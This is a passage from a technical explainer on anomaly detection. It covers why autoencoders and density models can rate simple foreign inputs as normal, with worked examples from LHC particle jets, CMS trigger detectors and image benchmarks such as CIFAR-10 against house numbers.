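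The physicists therefore measured the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that samples must move to match the training data. It rose when detection began to deteriorate, so they could use it to decide when to stop training. Using it directly as the loss removed the instability, and its lowest value coincided with the best detection. Computing the distance took about 90 per cent of the time for each batch of data and could make training up to ten times slower than for the original normalized autoencoder. The inputs in this test had only eight numbers each, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well on images.

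## Particle jets, where simpler inputs score as normal

When Yoon and colleagues left the digit 1 out of training, their ordinary autoencoder rated images of it as more normal than the digits it had learned. Particle physicists found the same reversal in particle jets. They could investigate its cause by swapping which jets they treated as normal and which as anomalies.

Most jets at the LHC come from a light quark or a gluon, the particle that carries the force between quarks. These ordinary jets usually have most of their energy in one narrow core. A top quark decays into three lighter quarks, and if it moves fast enough, their sprays of particles merge into a single jet with three cores. Physicists turn a jet into an image by dividing the area it covers into small squares, one for each pixel. A pixel's brightness is the share of the jet's momentum that lands in its square, and most pixels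 are empty.

In the standard test, an autoencoder trains on ordinary jets and then has to flag top jets. Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, ran this test on simulated jets. They used 40 × 40 pixel images, each scaled so that its pixel values summed to one. The network compressed the 1,600 pixels to 32 numbers. After training on 100,000 ordinary jets, it flagged top jets with an AUROC of 0.912.

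They then trained the same kind of network on 100,000 top jets and tested how well it flagged ordinary jets. Its AUROC was 0.365, worse than random guessing.

The training data did make a difference. The second network rebuilt top jets better than the first, and ordinary jets less well. To see how large the effect was, suppose that the training data had no influence on how the network ranks jets. A random top jet would then have a higher error than a random ordinary jet with probability 0.912 in both tests, and the reversed test would give 1 − 0.912 = 0.088. The actual value is higher by 0.277. In general, the effect of the training data on the ranking is

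A(top) + A(ordinary) − 1

where each A is the AUROC for flagging that kind of jet. The result is zero if the ranking ignores the training data and one if both tests are perfect. Finke and colleagues propose this measure, which they describe as the area between two curves. They also propose the difference between the two AUROCs, here 0.55, as a measure of bias.

### What the network learns about a jet

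Finke and colleagues tracked how a network reconstructed one top jet during training. After the first epoch it produced the average top jet, and after ten it produced a smeared version of the brightest pixels. After about 100 epochs it rebuilt the four brightest pixels very well but still ignored most of the dimmer ones. Longer training changed little. The loss squares the error of each pixel, so the bright pixels dominate it, and learning the dim ones would probably have disturbed the network's reconstruction of the bright ones.

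A small calculation shows why this favours simple jets. Suppose a network copies the four brightest pixels exactly and outputs zero everywhere else. One jet has five occupied pixels, with brightnesses of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, so the network misses one pixel and the squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025. Another jet spreads its momentum evenly over ten pixels of 0.1 each, so the network misses six and the squared error is 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, 24 times as large. The first jet has the lower error whichever kind of jet the network trained on.

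The trained networks behaved similarly. In both, the reconstruction error tended to rise with the number of non-zero pixels, and top jets have more of these on average. Pixel count is only part of the explanation, because ordinary jets were still easier to rebuild than top jets with the same number of non-zero pixels, even for the network trained on top jets. Finke and colleagues attribute this to the three cores of a top jet, which make its image more intricate. They use the term "complexity bias" for the tendency of simple inputs to get low reconstruction error whether or not they are normal.

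### Why gap filling is not enough

Finke and colleagues write that the network trained on top jets learned to "interpolate" ordinary ones. The lopsided results might seem to support this, because ordinary jets could lie among the top jets, while top jets lie beyond the range of the ordinary ones.

But local interpolation would at most explain why ordinary jets look about as normal as the top jets around them, not why they look *more* normal than the jets the network trained on. Swapping the two kinds of jet in the reversed test changed which inputs were familiar but not which were simple. If familiarity had determined the error, the ranking would have reversed, but ordinary jets had the lower error both times.

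Comparing jets with equal numbers of pixels strengthens this conclusion but doesn't rule out some gap filling as well. Two jets with 30 occupied pixels each can still look different, and the experiment did not establish which ordinary jets are surrounded by top jets. More training data would probably not have fixed the problem, since the reconstruction error had already stopped falling as the training set grew.

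The standard test did not reveal the failure because its anomaly was the more complex kind of jet. The bias toward scoring simpler jets as normal therefore helped the detector, and an autoencoder that reconstructed jets poorly still got a high AUROC. *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers* (Dillon, Favaro and colleagues, 2023) lists an AUROC of 0.89 for an earlier autoencoder on top jets but no result for it on the reversed test.

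A new particle may produce jets that are simpler than ordinary ones. In some theories, dark matter particles carry off part of a jet unseen, leaving what is called a semivisible jet. The semivisible jets that Favaro, Krämer and colleagues (2025) study in *Semi-visible jets, energy-based models, and self-supervision* contain fewer visible particles than ordinary jets, so an autoencoder biased towards simple images would tend to score them as normal. Because of this bias, Finke and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a detector on one kind of anomaly also run the test in reverse.

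### Brighter pixels and a blurred loss

Finke and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by brightening the dim pixels before training. They applied a function to every pixel and then rescaled the image so that its pixels again summed to one. They also tried a loss that blurs both the input and the reconstruction before comparing them, so that a core displaced by one pixel costs little. The table gives the average AUROC over four networks:

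| Change to the images or the loss | Flagging top jets | Flagging ordinary jets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.365 |
| Square root of brightness | 0.919 | 0.566 |
| Fourth root of brightness | 0.744 | 0.686 |
| Logarithmic brightness | 0.840 | 0.662 |
| All occupied pixels equal | 0.404 | 0.704 |
| Blurred loss only | 0.928 | 0.486 |
| Blurred loss and square root | 0.897 | 0.623 |

In the example with five and ten pixels, taking the fourth root reduces the ratio of the two errors from 24 to 2.5. Making all occupied pixels equal can reverse which error is larger. Each occupied pixel in an image with N of them then has a brightness of 1/N, so if the network misses them all, the squared error is N × (1/N)² = 1/N. That is 0.05 for 20 pixels and 0.02 for 50, so the simpler image now looks more anomalous.

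This helps explain the last column, but it also makes the improvement less impressive. A detector that has no neural network and flags jets with few non-zero pixels did at least as well on ordinary jets as any of these autoencoders. The autoencoders had mostly replaced a bias towards simple images with a bias against them. Finke and colleagues say that no one has yet developed a powerful autoencoder that works for any kind of anomalous jet.

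### Normalized autoencoders in both directions

Dillon and colleagues applied the normalized autoencoder to the same two kinds of jet. Its training raises the error on unfamiliar images that the network rebuilds well, so a network trained this way on top jets should no longer give ordinary jets such low errors.

| Network | Flagging top jets | Flagging ordinary jets | Sum minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
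| Finke and colleagues, unchanged images | 0.912 | 0.365 | 0.28 |
| Dillon and colleagues, before normalization | 0.875 | 0.579 | 0.45 |
| Dillon and colleagues, after normalization | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Normalization made the detector work almost equally well in both directions. At a threshold that catches 20 per cent of the ordinary jets, the network falsely flagged one top jet in 350, compared with one in 12 before normalization. In the other direction, the false-flag rate fell only slightly, from one in 68 to one in 80.

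The network Dillon and colleagues used already scored above chance on ordinary jets before normalization, so some of the progress since 2021 has another source. They had blurred the images slightly and used a code of three numbers on a sphere instead of 32 unrestricted numbers. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The normalized network still missed some ordinary jets. The errors for ordinary jets formed two peaks, one well above most top jets and one overlapping the top jets' peak. Dillon and colleagues conclude that the network cannot distinguish some ordinary jets from top jets. Training on top jets was also less stable, because the sampling sometimes collapsed, which never happened when training on ordinary jets. They stopped training after 50 epochs or when the sampling collapsed, and kept the version whose loss was closest to zero while its errors remained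 stable.

A further test used two kinds of jet from hypothetical dark matter particles, one mostly sparser than ordinary jets and one with extra structure. Dillon and colleagues raised each pixel's brightness to a power n before training. Small values of n helped the network find the sparse jets, while larger values helped it find the structured ones, especially at strict thresholds. They suggest n = 0.2 as a compromise, though it was not the best choice for either kind of jet.

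This dependence is unavoidable for a score based on density. Suppose a brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that 0.01 and 0.81 have the same density. If y is the square root of x, its density is 2y. The two values become 0.1 and 0.9, with densities of 0.2 and 1.8. The dimmer value now has one ninth the density of the brighter one and so scores as more anomalous, although the jets have not changed. Normalization reduces complexity bias, but the choice of input still influences which jets count as rare.

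Favaro and colleagues tried to make that choice less arbitrary by letting a network learn the input. They trained it to give similar outputs for a jet and a rotated or shifted copy, and different outputs for a jet and a copy with some particles removed. A normalized autoencoder then scored the outputs. They report that this method was more robust across semivisible jets than a classifier trained on one signal. But by training with removed particles, they assumed that an anomalous jet has fewer particles than an ordinary one.

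### Semivisible jets among top quarks

The CMS Collaboration's Wasserstein version, from October 2025, used a harder background of normal jets, taken from simulated collisions that produce a top quark and its antiparticle. These jets include some with several cores and some from single quarks and gluons, and some contain invisible particles called neutrinos. According to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, they are the closest known counterpart of semivisible jets.

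An ordinary autoencoder trained on these jets had an AUROC close to 0.5 for semivisible ones. Reducing its code from six numbers to five, four, three and two gave similar results, so an oversized code can't explain the failure. During training, the AUROC rose and then fell back towards 0.5, even though the network kept getting better at rebuilding the normal jets.

Unlike the 0.365 on the reversed test, an AUROC of 0.5 suggests that the network rebuilt both kinds of jet about equally well overall. The physicists call this outlier reconstruction, but they did not establish whether the semivisible jets lay in gaps between the varied normal ones, so interpolation is a possible but unproven explanation.

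The new version uses the Wasserstein distance between the network's samples and the normal jets as its loss, so training requires computing how a change in the weights would shift every sampling step. The detector separated semivisible jets from the background as well as or better than the earlier normalized versions across a range of particle masses and invisible fractions. Repeated training from different starting weights changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. The detector did equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so the new loss could prevent the identity shortcut without a narrow code.

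The physicists also reversed the test, training the network on one type of semivisible jet and testing it on the top-quark background. The network identified the top-quark jets as anomalous, which the physicists take as evidence that the method reduces complexity bias.

Training never used semivisible jets, but the physicists did use them to tune the sampling. They looked for the settings with the highest AUROC among those whose samples matched the normal jets. They rejected higher-scoring settings that matched badly, which limits the advantage from this tuning but doesn't remove it. Someone looking for an unknown particle would have no such jets to tune with.

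Anomalies in the training data can also weaken the detector, and no density score can separate a signal that overlaps too much with the background. Larger inputs also make the Wasserstein distance harder to estimate. With d numbers per input, the error from n samples shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many samples. That is 256 times as many for the eight numbers used here, and it would be 2^1600 times as many for a 40 × 40 image. The physicists suggest averaging distances along many single directions instead, which avoids this growth.

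### Triggers that select anomalous collisions

Complexity bias matters most where nobody can examine the rejected events later. The LHC produces far too many collisions to store, so a system called the trigger selects which to keep within microseconds. At the CMS experiment, the first stage of the trigger keeps about 100,000 of the 40 million events per second. Two anomaly detectors now run alongside the conventional selections at this stage (Vami 2026, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*). Both were trained on events that CMS had recorded at random.

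The first, AXOL1TL, examines the particles and jets that the trigger has already identified. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that it takes up to 19 of these objects as input and runs in 50 nanoseconds. It is a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number in the code. Earlier versions computed the anomaly score from the means, so the trigger needed only the encoder. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that the fifth version, introduced in 2025, uses the squared reconstruction error instead and adds a component that extracts features from the data. At the same total rate, it caught a larger share of most simulated signals than the fourth version did.

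The second detector, CICADA, works on an 18 × 14 pixel image of where particles deposited energy. A full autoencoder would be too large for the trigger's hardware, so the physicists trained a much smaller network that predicts the autoencoder's score directly from the image in roughly 100 nanoseconds.

The ATLAS experiment has since introduced its own anomaly detector, GELATO. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports that it was deployed for the 2026 data taking. GELATO uses the encoder of a variational autoencoder at the first stage and a simpler autoencoder at the second. Giacalone gives its current rates as 1 event per second at the first stage and 0.1 at the second, and its target rates as 500 and 10.

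The two CMS detectors selected more than four billion events in 2024. Vami shows that the masses of muon pairs in the AXOL1TL events have clear peaks at known particles, including the J/ψ and the Z boson. The Z boson, which is rarer and more energetic, stands out more. These peaks confirm that the events contain sensible physics. Vami describes a search for new particles as the next step.

*Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that events selected by AXOL1TL tend to differ from those the regular trigger selects, and that both detectors rate events with more particles and jets as more anomalous. Complexity bias would produce these higher ratings, but so would an accurate density score if such events are rare. Training a detector on simulated events with many objects and checking whether it flags simpler ones could help separate the two explanations.

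Counting particles can be useful when the expected anomaly has many of them. In *Triggering Dark Showers with Conditional Dual Auto-Encoders*, Anzalone, Chhibra and colleagues (2023) designed an autoencoder for the second stage of the CMS trigger, partly to detect showers of many low-energy particles spread in all directions. They set every occupied pixel to one, so that the total roughly counts the particle tracks, and report excellent detection of several simulated signals. Finke and colleagues had also made all occupied pixels equal, but they then rescaled each image to sum to one, which made the pixels of complex images dimmer. Their AUROC for top jets fell to 0.404. Anzalone and colleagues left the pixels at one, which may explain part of the difference, though the two studies also used different networks and signals.

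## Image density models that rate foreign images as more likely

Density models can also rate simple, unfamiliar inputs as more normal than their own training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of common objects such as dogs, horses and trucks. Glow gave a higher likelihood to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, than to the photographs it had trained on.

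The table shows the average score in bits per dimension, which is the negative log₂-likelihood of an image divided by the number of values in it. A lower score means the model rates the image as more likely.

| Training data | Training images | Unseen images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

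The difference between 3.464 and 2.389 bits is per value, and each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The total difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigns a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical unseen photograph.

A Glow trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely, so the failure occurred in only one direction. Images of a single flat colour scored 0.589 on the CIFAR-10 model, better than any of the datasets. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference. The CIFAR-10 model rated the house numbers as more likely throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Two other kinds of density model failed in the same way: a variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it.

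As with the particle jets, interpolation could make the house numbers look at most about as likely as the photographs around them, so some other mechanism must make the model rate them as more likely.

### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for that mechanism inside the flow. They mainly studied RealNVP, an older relative of Glow. Each of its layers leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to transform the rest:

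new value = (old value + t) · exp(s)

A neural network computes t and s from the unchanged pixels. The log-likelihood of an image is the log density of the final values under a bell curve, plus the sum of all the s. A large s therefore raises the likelihood, but only if the final values stay small, which requires −t to accurately predict the old value.

If the network predicts a pixel to within about 0.1, it can multiply the remainder by 10 and still get a value of about 1, which adds log 10 = 2.3 to the log-likelihood. If it predicts the pixel to within 0.01, it can multiply by 100 and add 4.6. Images of house numbers contain many flat patches of colour. Pixels in such patches are easy to predict from their neighbours, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that s was especially large there.

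This fits an earlier observation by Nalisnick and colleagues, who split Glow's likelihood into its two terms. The house numbers had a slightly lower density under the bell curve than the photographs, but a much higher value of the other term, which measures how far the flow stretches the space around an image.

The prediction rule works on images the flow was not trained on. A RealNVP trained on images of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. In a second experiment, each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other half. The first layer did this badly, but the later ones were almost perfect, even on digits. Since the top of a digit cannot be predicted this well from its bottom alone, the later layers must have had other information. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the first layer had encoded information about one half of the image in the other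 half, and the next layer decoded it.

"Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data" tests this explanation by adding a bottleneck, a layer with few units, to the network that computes s and t. The bottleneck makes it harder for the flow to exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels and to pass information between its coupling layers. In a flow trained on clothing, it lowered the likelihood of the foreign digits without changing that of the clothing, so the clothing correctly ranked higher. In a flow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it helped, but house numbers still ranked slightly above the portraits. The mechanism therefore accounts for much of the failure in these flows but perhaps not all of it. PixelCNN can also exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels, but it has no coupling layers to pass information between.

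A small patch of a house number can look just like a patch of sky in a photograph, so the flow's training images may already contain many such patches. This is not gap filling between whole images. The closest parallel is the autoencoder that rebuilt unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts of digits.

The training objective allows a model to rate foreign images as more likely than its training images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of foreign images, another density exists that gives every training image the same likelihood as before and every foreign image an arbitrarily high density. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images, which together hold at most half the probability, and moves the rest into a small region around the foreign images. Since both densities have the same training loss, the choice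 between them depends on the network's design and the training procedure. When the researchers explicitly trained normalizing flows to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one, the flows could separate them, so they had enough capacity to do so.

### High density where samples almost never fall

A model trained on images of clothing doesn't generate digits, even though it assigns them a higher likelihood than its own samples. This is possible because the likelihood is a density, or probability per unit of volume, so a region with a very high density can contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

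Consider a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. At a distance r from the centre, its log density is

log p = −(3,072/2) · log 2π − r²/2

A standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared values, each averaging 1, so samples lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55. The density at the centre is e^1,536, or about 10^667, times that of a typical sample, yet fewer than one sample in ten trillion falls within a distance of 50. If normal images followed this distribution, a perfect density model would rate an image at the centre as more likely than every normal image.

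Nalisnick and colleagues explained the house numbers with a similar argument. They approximated the log-likelihood near the average image by a quadratic, and assumed that photographs and house numbers have the same average. For a version of Glow that stretches space by the same factor everywhere, the difference in average log-likelihood then depends only on how widely the pixel values vary. Summed over the image, the variances in the three colour channels were 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for photographs and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, so the house numbers lie closer to the centre.

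Small differences in each dimension can add up to a large one. Suppose a model is a bell curve with a variance of 1 in each dimension. If foreign data have the same average but a variance of 0.8, their average log density is higher than that of data matching the model by (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1 per dimension, or about 307 over 3,072 dimensions. The researchers could also raise the likelihood of both datasets by making the images greyer, which moves the pixel values towards the middle.

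In the example, the true density is highest at the centre, so no amount of training data would lower it. The high density there therefore does not come from interpolation, even though the centre lies between the samples.

A common remedy is the typicality test, which flags an image if its log-likelihood is unusually high or low. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tested it with a modern flow trained on CIFAR-10. On house numbers, it raised the AUROC from 0.105 for plain likelihood to 0.790. On celebrity portraits, whose likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10 photographs, it scored 0.421, below chance. It also wrongly flagged simple CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, because their likelihoods are very high.

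Researchers disagree about whether real failures have this cause. Bomatter and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who blame errors in the learned density instead. The example also can't be applied directly to the flow's own bell curve. In Glow, the bell-curve term of the likelihood was lower for the house numbers than for the photographs, so the house numbers lay further from the curve's centre.

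### Regions with fewer dimensions

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* why the failure affects simple foreign images but not complex ones. Simple images have fewer independent ways to vary, so they lie near a manifold of lower dimension. A model can assign high density around such a manifold while placing almost none of its total probability there.

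They illustrate this with a three-dimensional model made of two bell-shaped clusters. The normal cluster has a width of σ in two directions and a tiny width of ε in the third, like a pancake. The foreign cluster has a width of σ in one direction and ε in the other two, like a needle. The foreign cluster holds a fraction δ of the probability. The ratio of the densities at the two centres is

p(foreign) / p(normal) = δ/(1 − δ) · σ/ε

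With σ = 1, ε = 0.000001 and δ = 0.0001, only one sample in 10,000 comes from the needle, but the density at its centre is 100 times as high.

The effect grows quickly with the difference in dimension. If the foreign cluster is thin in k more directions than the normal one, the factor σ/ε becomes (σ/ε)^k. If σ is 100 times ε and the foreign images have ten fewer dimensions, the factor is 10^20. Even if one sample in a quadrillion came from the foreign cluster, the density there would be 100,000 times that of the normal cluster. If the foreign images instead have more dimensions than the normal ones, giving them a high density would take up so much probability that the model would often generate them. Training would penalize this, because it would leave less probability for the training data.

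The clusters in this example can be any distance apart, so the fault does not depend on interpolation. The example shows that a nearly correct model can have this fault, but it does not explain why a trained flow would put the needle where images of house numbers lie. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

Their detector accepts an image as normal only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high. The local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the model's density extends around the image, and the detector estimates it from the trained model alone. They report that it matches or surpasses the best earlier methods using the same models. Bomatter and colleagues object that for flows the estimate requires the full matrix of the flow's derivatives, which takes too much computation for the most capable recent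 flows.

### Probability between separate groups

Density models do something similar to gap filling. Many generate data by passing random numbers from a bell curve through a neural network. The network is continuous, so if it produces outputs in two separate groups, it must also produce some in between.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculated how much probability the gap must receive. Let L be the largest slope of the generator, meaning that moving its input by a distance h moves its output by at most L·h. Let a be the probability of a group A, and r the width of the gap around it. The probability of A and the gap together is then at least

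Φ(r/L + Φ⁻¹(a))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. The bound is the same in any number of dimensions.

The refrigerated lorry's temperatures, which cluster around −20 °C and 4 °C with a standard deviation of 1 degree, provide a one-dimensional example. Almost no normal reading falls between −17 and 1, so the gap is 18 degrees wide. A generator with slope L needs a stretch of at least 18/L of its input to cross it. If both groups get equal probability, this stretch lies in the middle of the bell curve, from −9/L to 9/L. The table assumes that the generator crosses the gap at its maximum slope:

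| Largest slope L | Probability in the gap | −log density at −8 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 38% | 3.8 |
| 180 | 4% | 6.1 |
| 1,800 | 0.4% | 8.4 |

The score at −8 °C was 72.9 with the true density and 9.0 when three readings in 10,000 clustered there. All three generators therefore rate thawing food as more likely than if the training log had contained a few examples of it. A second formula from Salmona and colleagues implies that a generator would need a slope of at least e^72, or about 2 × 10^31, to match the true density exactly.

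The detector may still work. Under the true density, a threshold of about 3.5 flags 5 per cent of ordinary loads. The score for thawing food is close to that threshold with a slope of 18 but well above it with a slope of 180. Continuity puts a lower limit on the probability in the gap, but it doesn't make the gap more likely than the groups on either side, so it can't explain why image models rate house numbers as more likely.

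The limit also depends on how common the groups are. If one group makes up only 1 per cent of the data, the crossing lies in the tail of the bell curve. With a slope of 180, the gap must then contain at least 0.3 per cent of the probability, instead of 4 per cent. In many dimensions, the theorem doesn't determine where in the gap that probability lies, so an anomaly there may still have a very low density.

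The result covers variational autoencoders, most normalizing flows, and generative adversarial networks, whose generators learn to fool a second network. Engineers often limit the slope of such networks to make training more stable. Salmona and colleagues report that diffusion models, which build a sample in many small steps, separated the groups in their experiments without needing a steep network. However, diffusion models can also produce samples between groups.

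### Density depends on the coordinates

A better generator would put less probability in the gap, and a better flow might rely less on neighbouring pixels. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model could miss anomalies, because density depends on the coordinates that describe the data.

If y = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, the density of y is

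p(y) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises the density. Taking the square root of each pixel's brightness changed the density of particle jet images in this way. Replacing each of the lorry's temperatures with its percentile among normal trips is an extreme case. One per cent of normal trips falls in each percentile, so the density is the same everywhere. A perfect density model would then give every temperature the same score, even though the percentiles contain all the information in the original readings.

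One reply is that the argument doesn't apply to inputs that are impossible under normal conditions, because their density is zero and dividing zero by |f′(x)| still gives zero. If no photograph in the CIFAR-10 distribution could be a house number, a perfect model would detect every house number in any of these coordinates. The failure would then lie in the learned density, as Zhang and colleagues maintain. The argument matters when normal inputs and anomalies overlap, or when the density of anomalies is small but not zero. A trained flow gives every image some density, so its scores depend on the coordinates even for impossible inputs.

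Another reply is to compare two densities. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), where p(x|OOD) is the density of out-of-distribution inputs, is the same in all coordinates. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. The ratio determines the probability that an input is out-of-distribution, but computing it requires knowing what such inputs look like.

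Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same ratio to defend density as an anomaly score. Suppose anomalies are spread evenly, with constant density c, over the region where normal inputs occur. The ratio of anomalous to normal density is then c/p(x), so ranking inputs by low density is the same as ranking them by this ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more anomalies at the same rate of false alarms.

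Anomalies that are spread evenly in one set of coordinates are generally not spread evenly in another, so choosing coordinates means making an assumption about how anomalies are distributed. Anomalies spread evenly over the lorry's percentiles would have exactly the same distribution as normal readings, and no score could tell the two apart. House numbers violate the assumption of even spread in pixel space because they concentrate among smooth images. Järve and colleagues suspect that some change of coordinates can always make the anomalies evenly spread, but they leave this to future work.

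### Worse density models that detect more

Li and colleagues give examples in which a less accurate density model detects anomalies better. In the simplest one, normal inputs follow a bell curve centered at 0 and anomalies follow one centered at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a bell curve of the same width centered at μ, and the detector flags inputs to which the model assigns low density. The model is correct when μ = 0, but the detector works best when μ is far below 0.

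The AUROC can be calculated exactly. With μ = 0, the score depends on the distance from 0, so the detector also flags normal inputs well below zero, and its AUROC is 0.855. As μ moves towards −∞, the score ranks inputs by their value, and the AUROC rises to 0.921.

This improvement depends on where the anomalies are. If they were centred on −2, the correct model would still reach 0.855, while the shifted one would fall to 0.079. The example shows that fitting normal data and detecting a particular anomaly are different goals, but it gives an engineer who knows nothing about the anomalies no reason to choose the model that fits worse.

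Li and colleagues took the features that a standard classifier computes for ImageNet photographs, meaning the numbers in its last layer before the class scores, and modelled them with one bell-shaped cluster for each class. They then gradually replaced the measured shape of the clusters with a sphere. At every step, the model fitted the normal data worse but got better at detecting foreign images.

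Duarte and colleagues describe a weakness that may contribute to this result. The directions in which the data vary least can dominate a likelihood, because a small deviation along them lowers the density sharply. Yet these directions may carry little information about an image's overall content. Replacing the data's measured shape with a sphere gives all directions equal weight.

Li and colleagues also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on celebrity portraits. The flows that gave new portraits a higher likelihood were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. They also scored images by the training loss of a diffusion transformer, a more modern image generator, but this score failed to detect foreign images.

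### Scores computed from a classifier's features

Flows may detect foreign images better when trained on features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from an image classifier. Flows trained on the features of portraits or house numbers detected the other datasets with an AUROC close to 1. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 features rated house numbers as less likely than photographs, reversing the original failure, but their likelihoods overlapped and the AUROC was only 0.73. There are more than half as many features as pixel values, so having fewer dimensions can't explain the whole improvement.

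Järve and colleagues tested the idea with a diffusion model, which can estimate density more accurately. They trained it on the features of an 18-layer classifier and computed the likelihood of each new image's features. The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, as the foreign data. It was 0.731 with the roles reversed. They consider this competitive with leading methods but don't claim it is better.

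A simpler method measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Li and colleagues object that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained one on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs as foreign. Their detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the nearest class in units of that class's spread. Its AUROC was 0.537. The classifier had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two largely overlapped.

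The dogs' features overlap with the cats' instead of falling in a gap between training examples, so interpolation isn't responsible here either. A more accurate density would not help, because it would still be high where the cats are. The lorry's autoencoder also discards information, but it compares its output with the original readings, so the missing information appears as an error. A score based only on features involves no comparison with the original input.

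To estimate how much the extra features in larger classifiers can help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and foreign images, which no real detector could do. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from the internet, the linear classifier's AUROC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect score on a difficult test. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might separate some of the overlapping images.

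The existing detectors did worse than this limit, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector by more than 0.10 on average. But the researchers needed foreign images to find these directions, and directions chosen for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

### Testing the recovered noise

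Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method by Bomatter and colleagues, uses a continuous normalizing flow but not its likelihood. The flow turns random noise into an image by following a smooth path, and running it backwards turns an image into noise. SITN checks whether the 3,072 numbers recovered from an image look like independent draws from a standard bell curve, as they should for a normal image if the flow is accurate.

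SITN uses two tests. The first compares the distribution of the numbers with a bell curve, and the second looks for repeating patterns, which independent numbers would not have. SITN compares each result with the results for normal images held out of training and uses the more unusual of the two as its score. The all-zero point at the centre of the bell curve has the highest density of all, but it would fail the first test because 3,072 zeros don't resemble random draws.

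The table gives the AUROC of each score:

| Normal images | Foreign images | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Portraits | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| Portraits | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| Portraits | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |

SITN did not share the likelihood's complexity bias. Correcting that bias directly was less reliable. An earlier method adjusts the likelihood by the size of the compressed image file. This correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers to 0.782, but lowered it for portraits against house numbers from 0.179 to 0.077.

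The score of 0.671 on portraits shows that the problem isn't solved. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the portraits to the size of the CIFAR-10 images, which makes the test harder than enlarging the CIFAR-10 images would. An earlier detector, DiffPath, scored 0.999 on the same two datasets when its developers enlarged the smaller images, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging the images made them blurry, so the detector could tell the datasets apart by blur alone, without responding to their content.

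SITN also produces false alarms, because the flow does not reliably turn large areas of constant background into proper noise, even in normal photographs. The two tests detect only certain kinds of irregularity, so a foreign image would pass if its recovered numbers looked like ordinary noise. The method therefore also depends on the assumption that anomalies produce irregularities these tests can detect.

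In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) later applied these scores to EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They altered normal recordings to mimic accidents that could happen in a hospital, such as swapped channels or the wrong sampling rate. Scores from a generative model, including SITN, detected the changes considerably better than scores from a classifier, most of which the researchers found largely useless for this purpose. Both kinds of score helped predict when a diagnostic classifier would make mistakes, because some of its errors came from normal recordings that were hard to classify.

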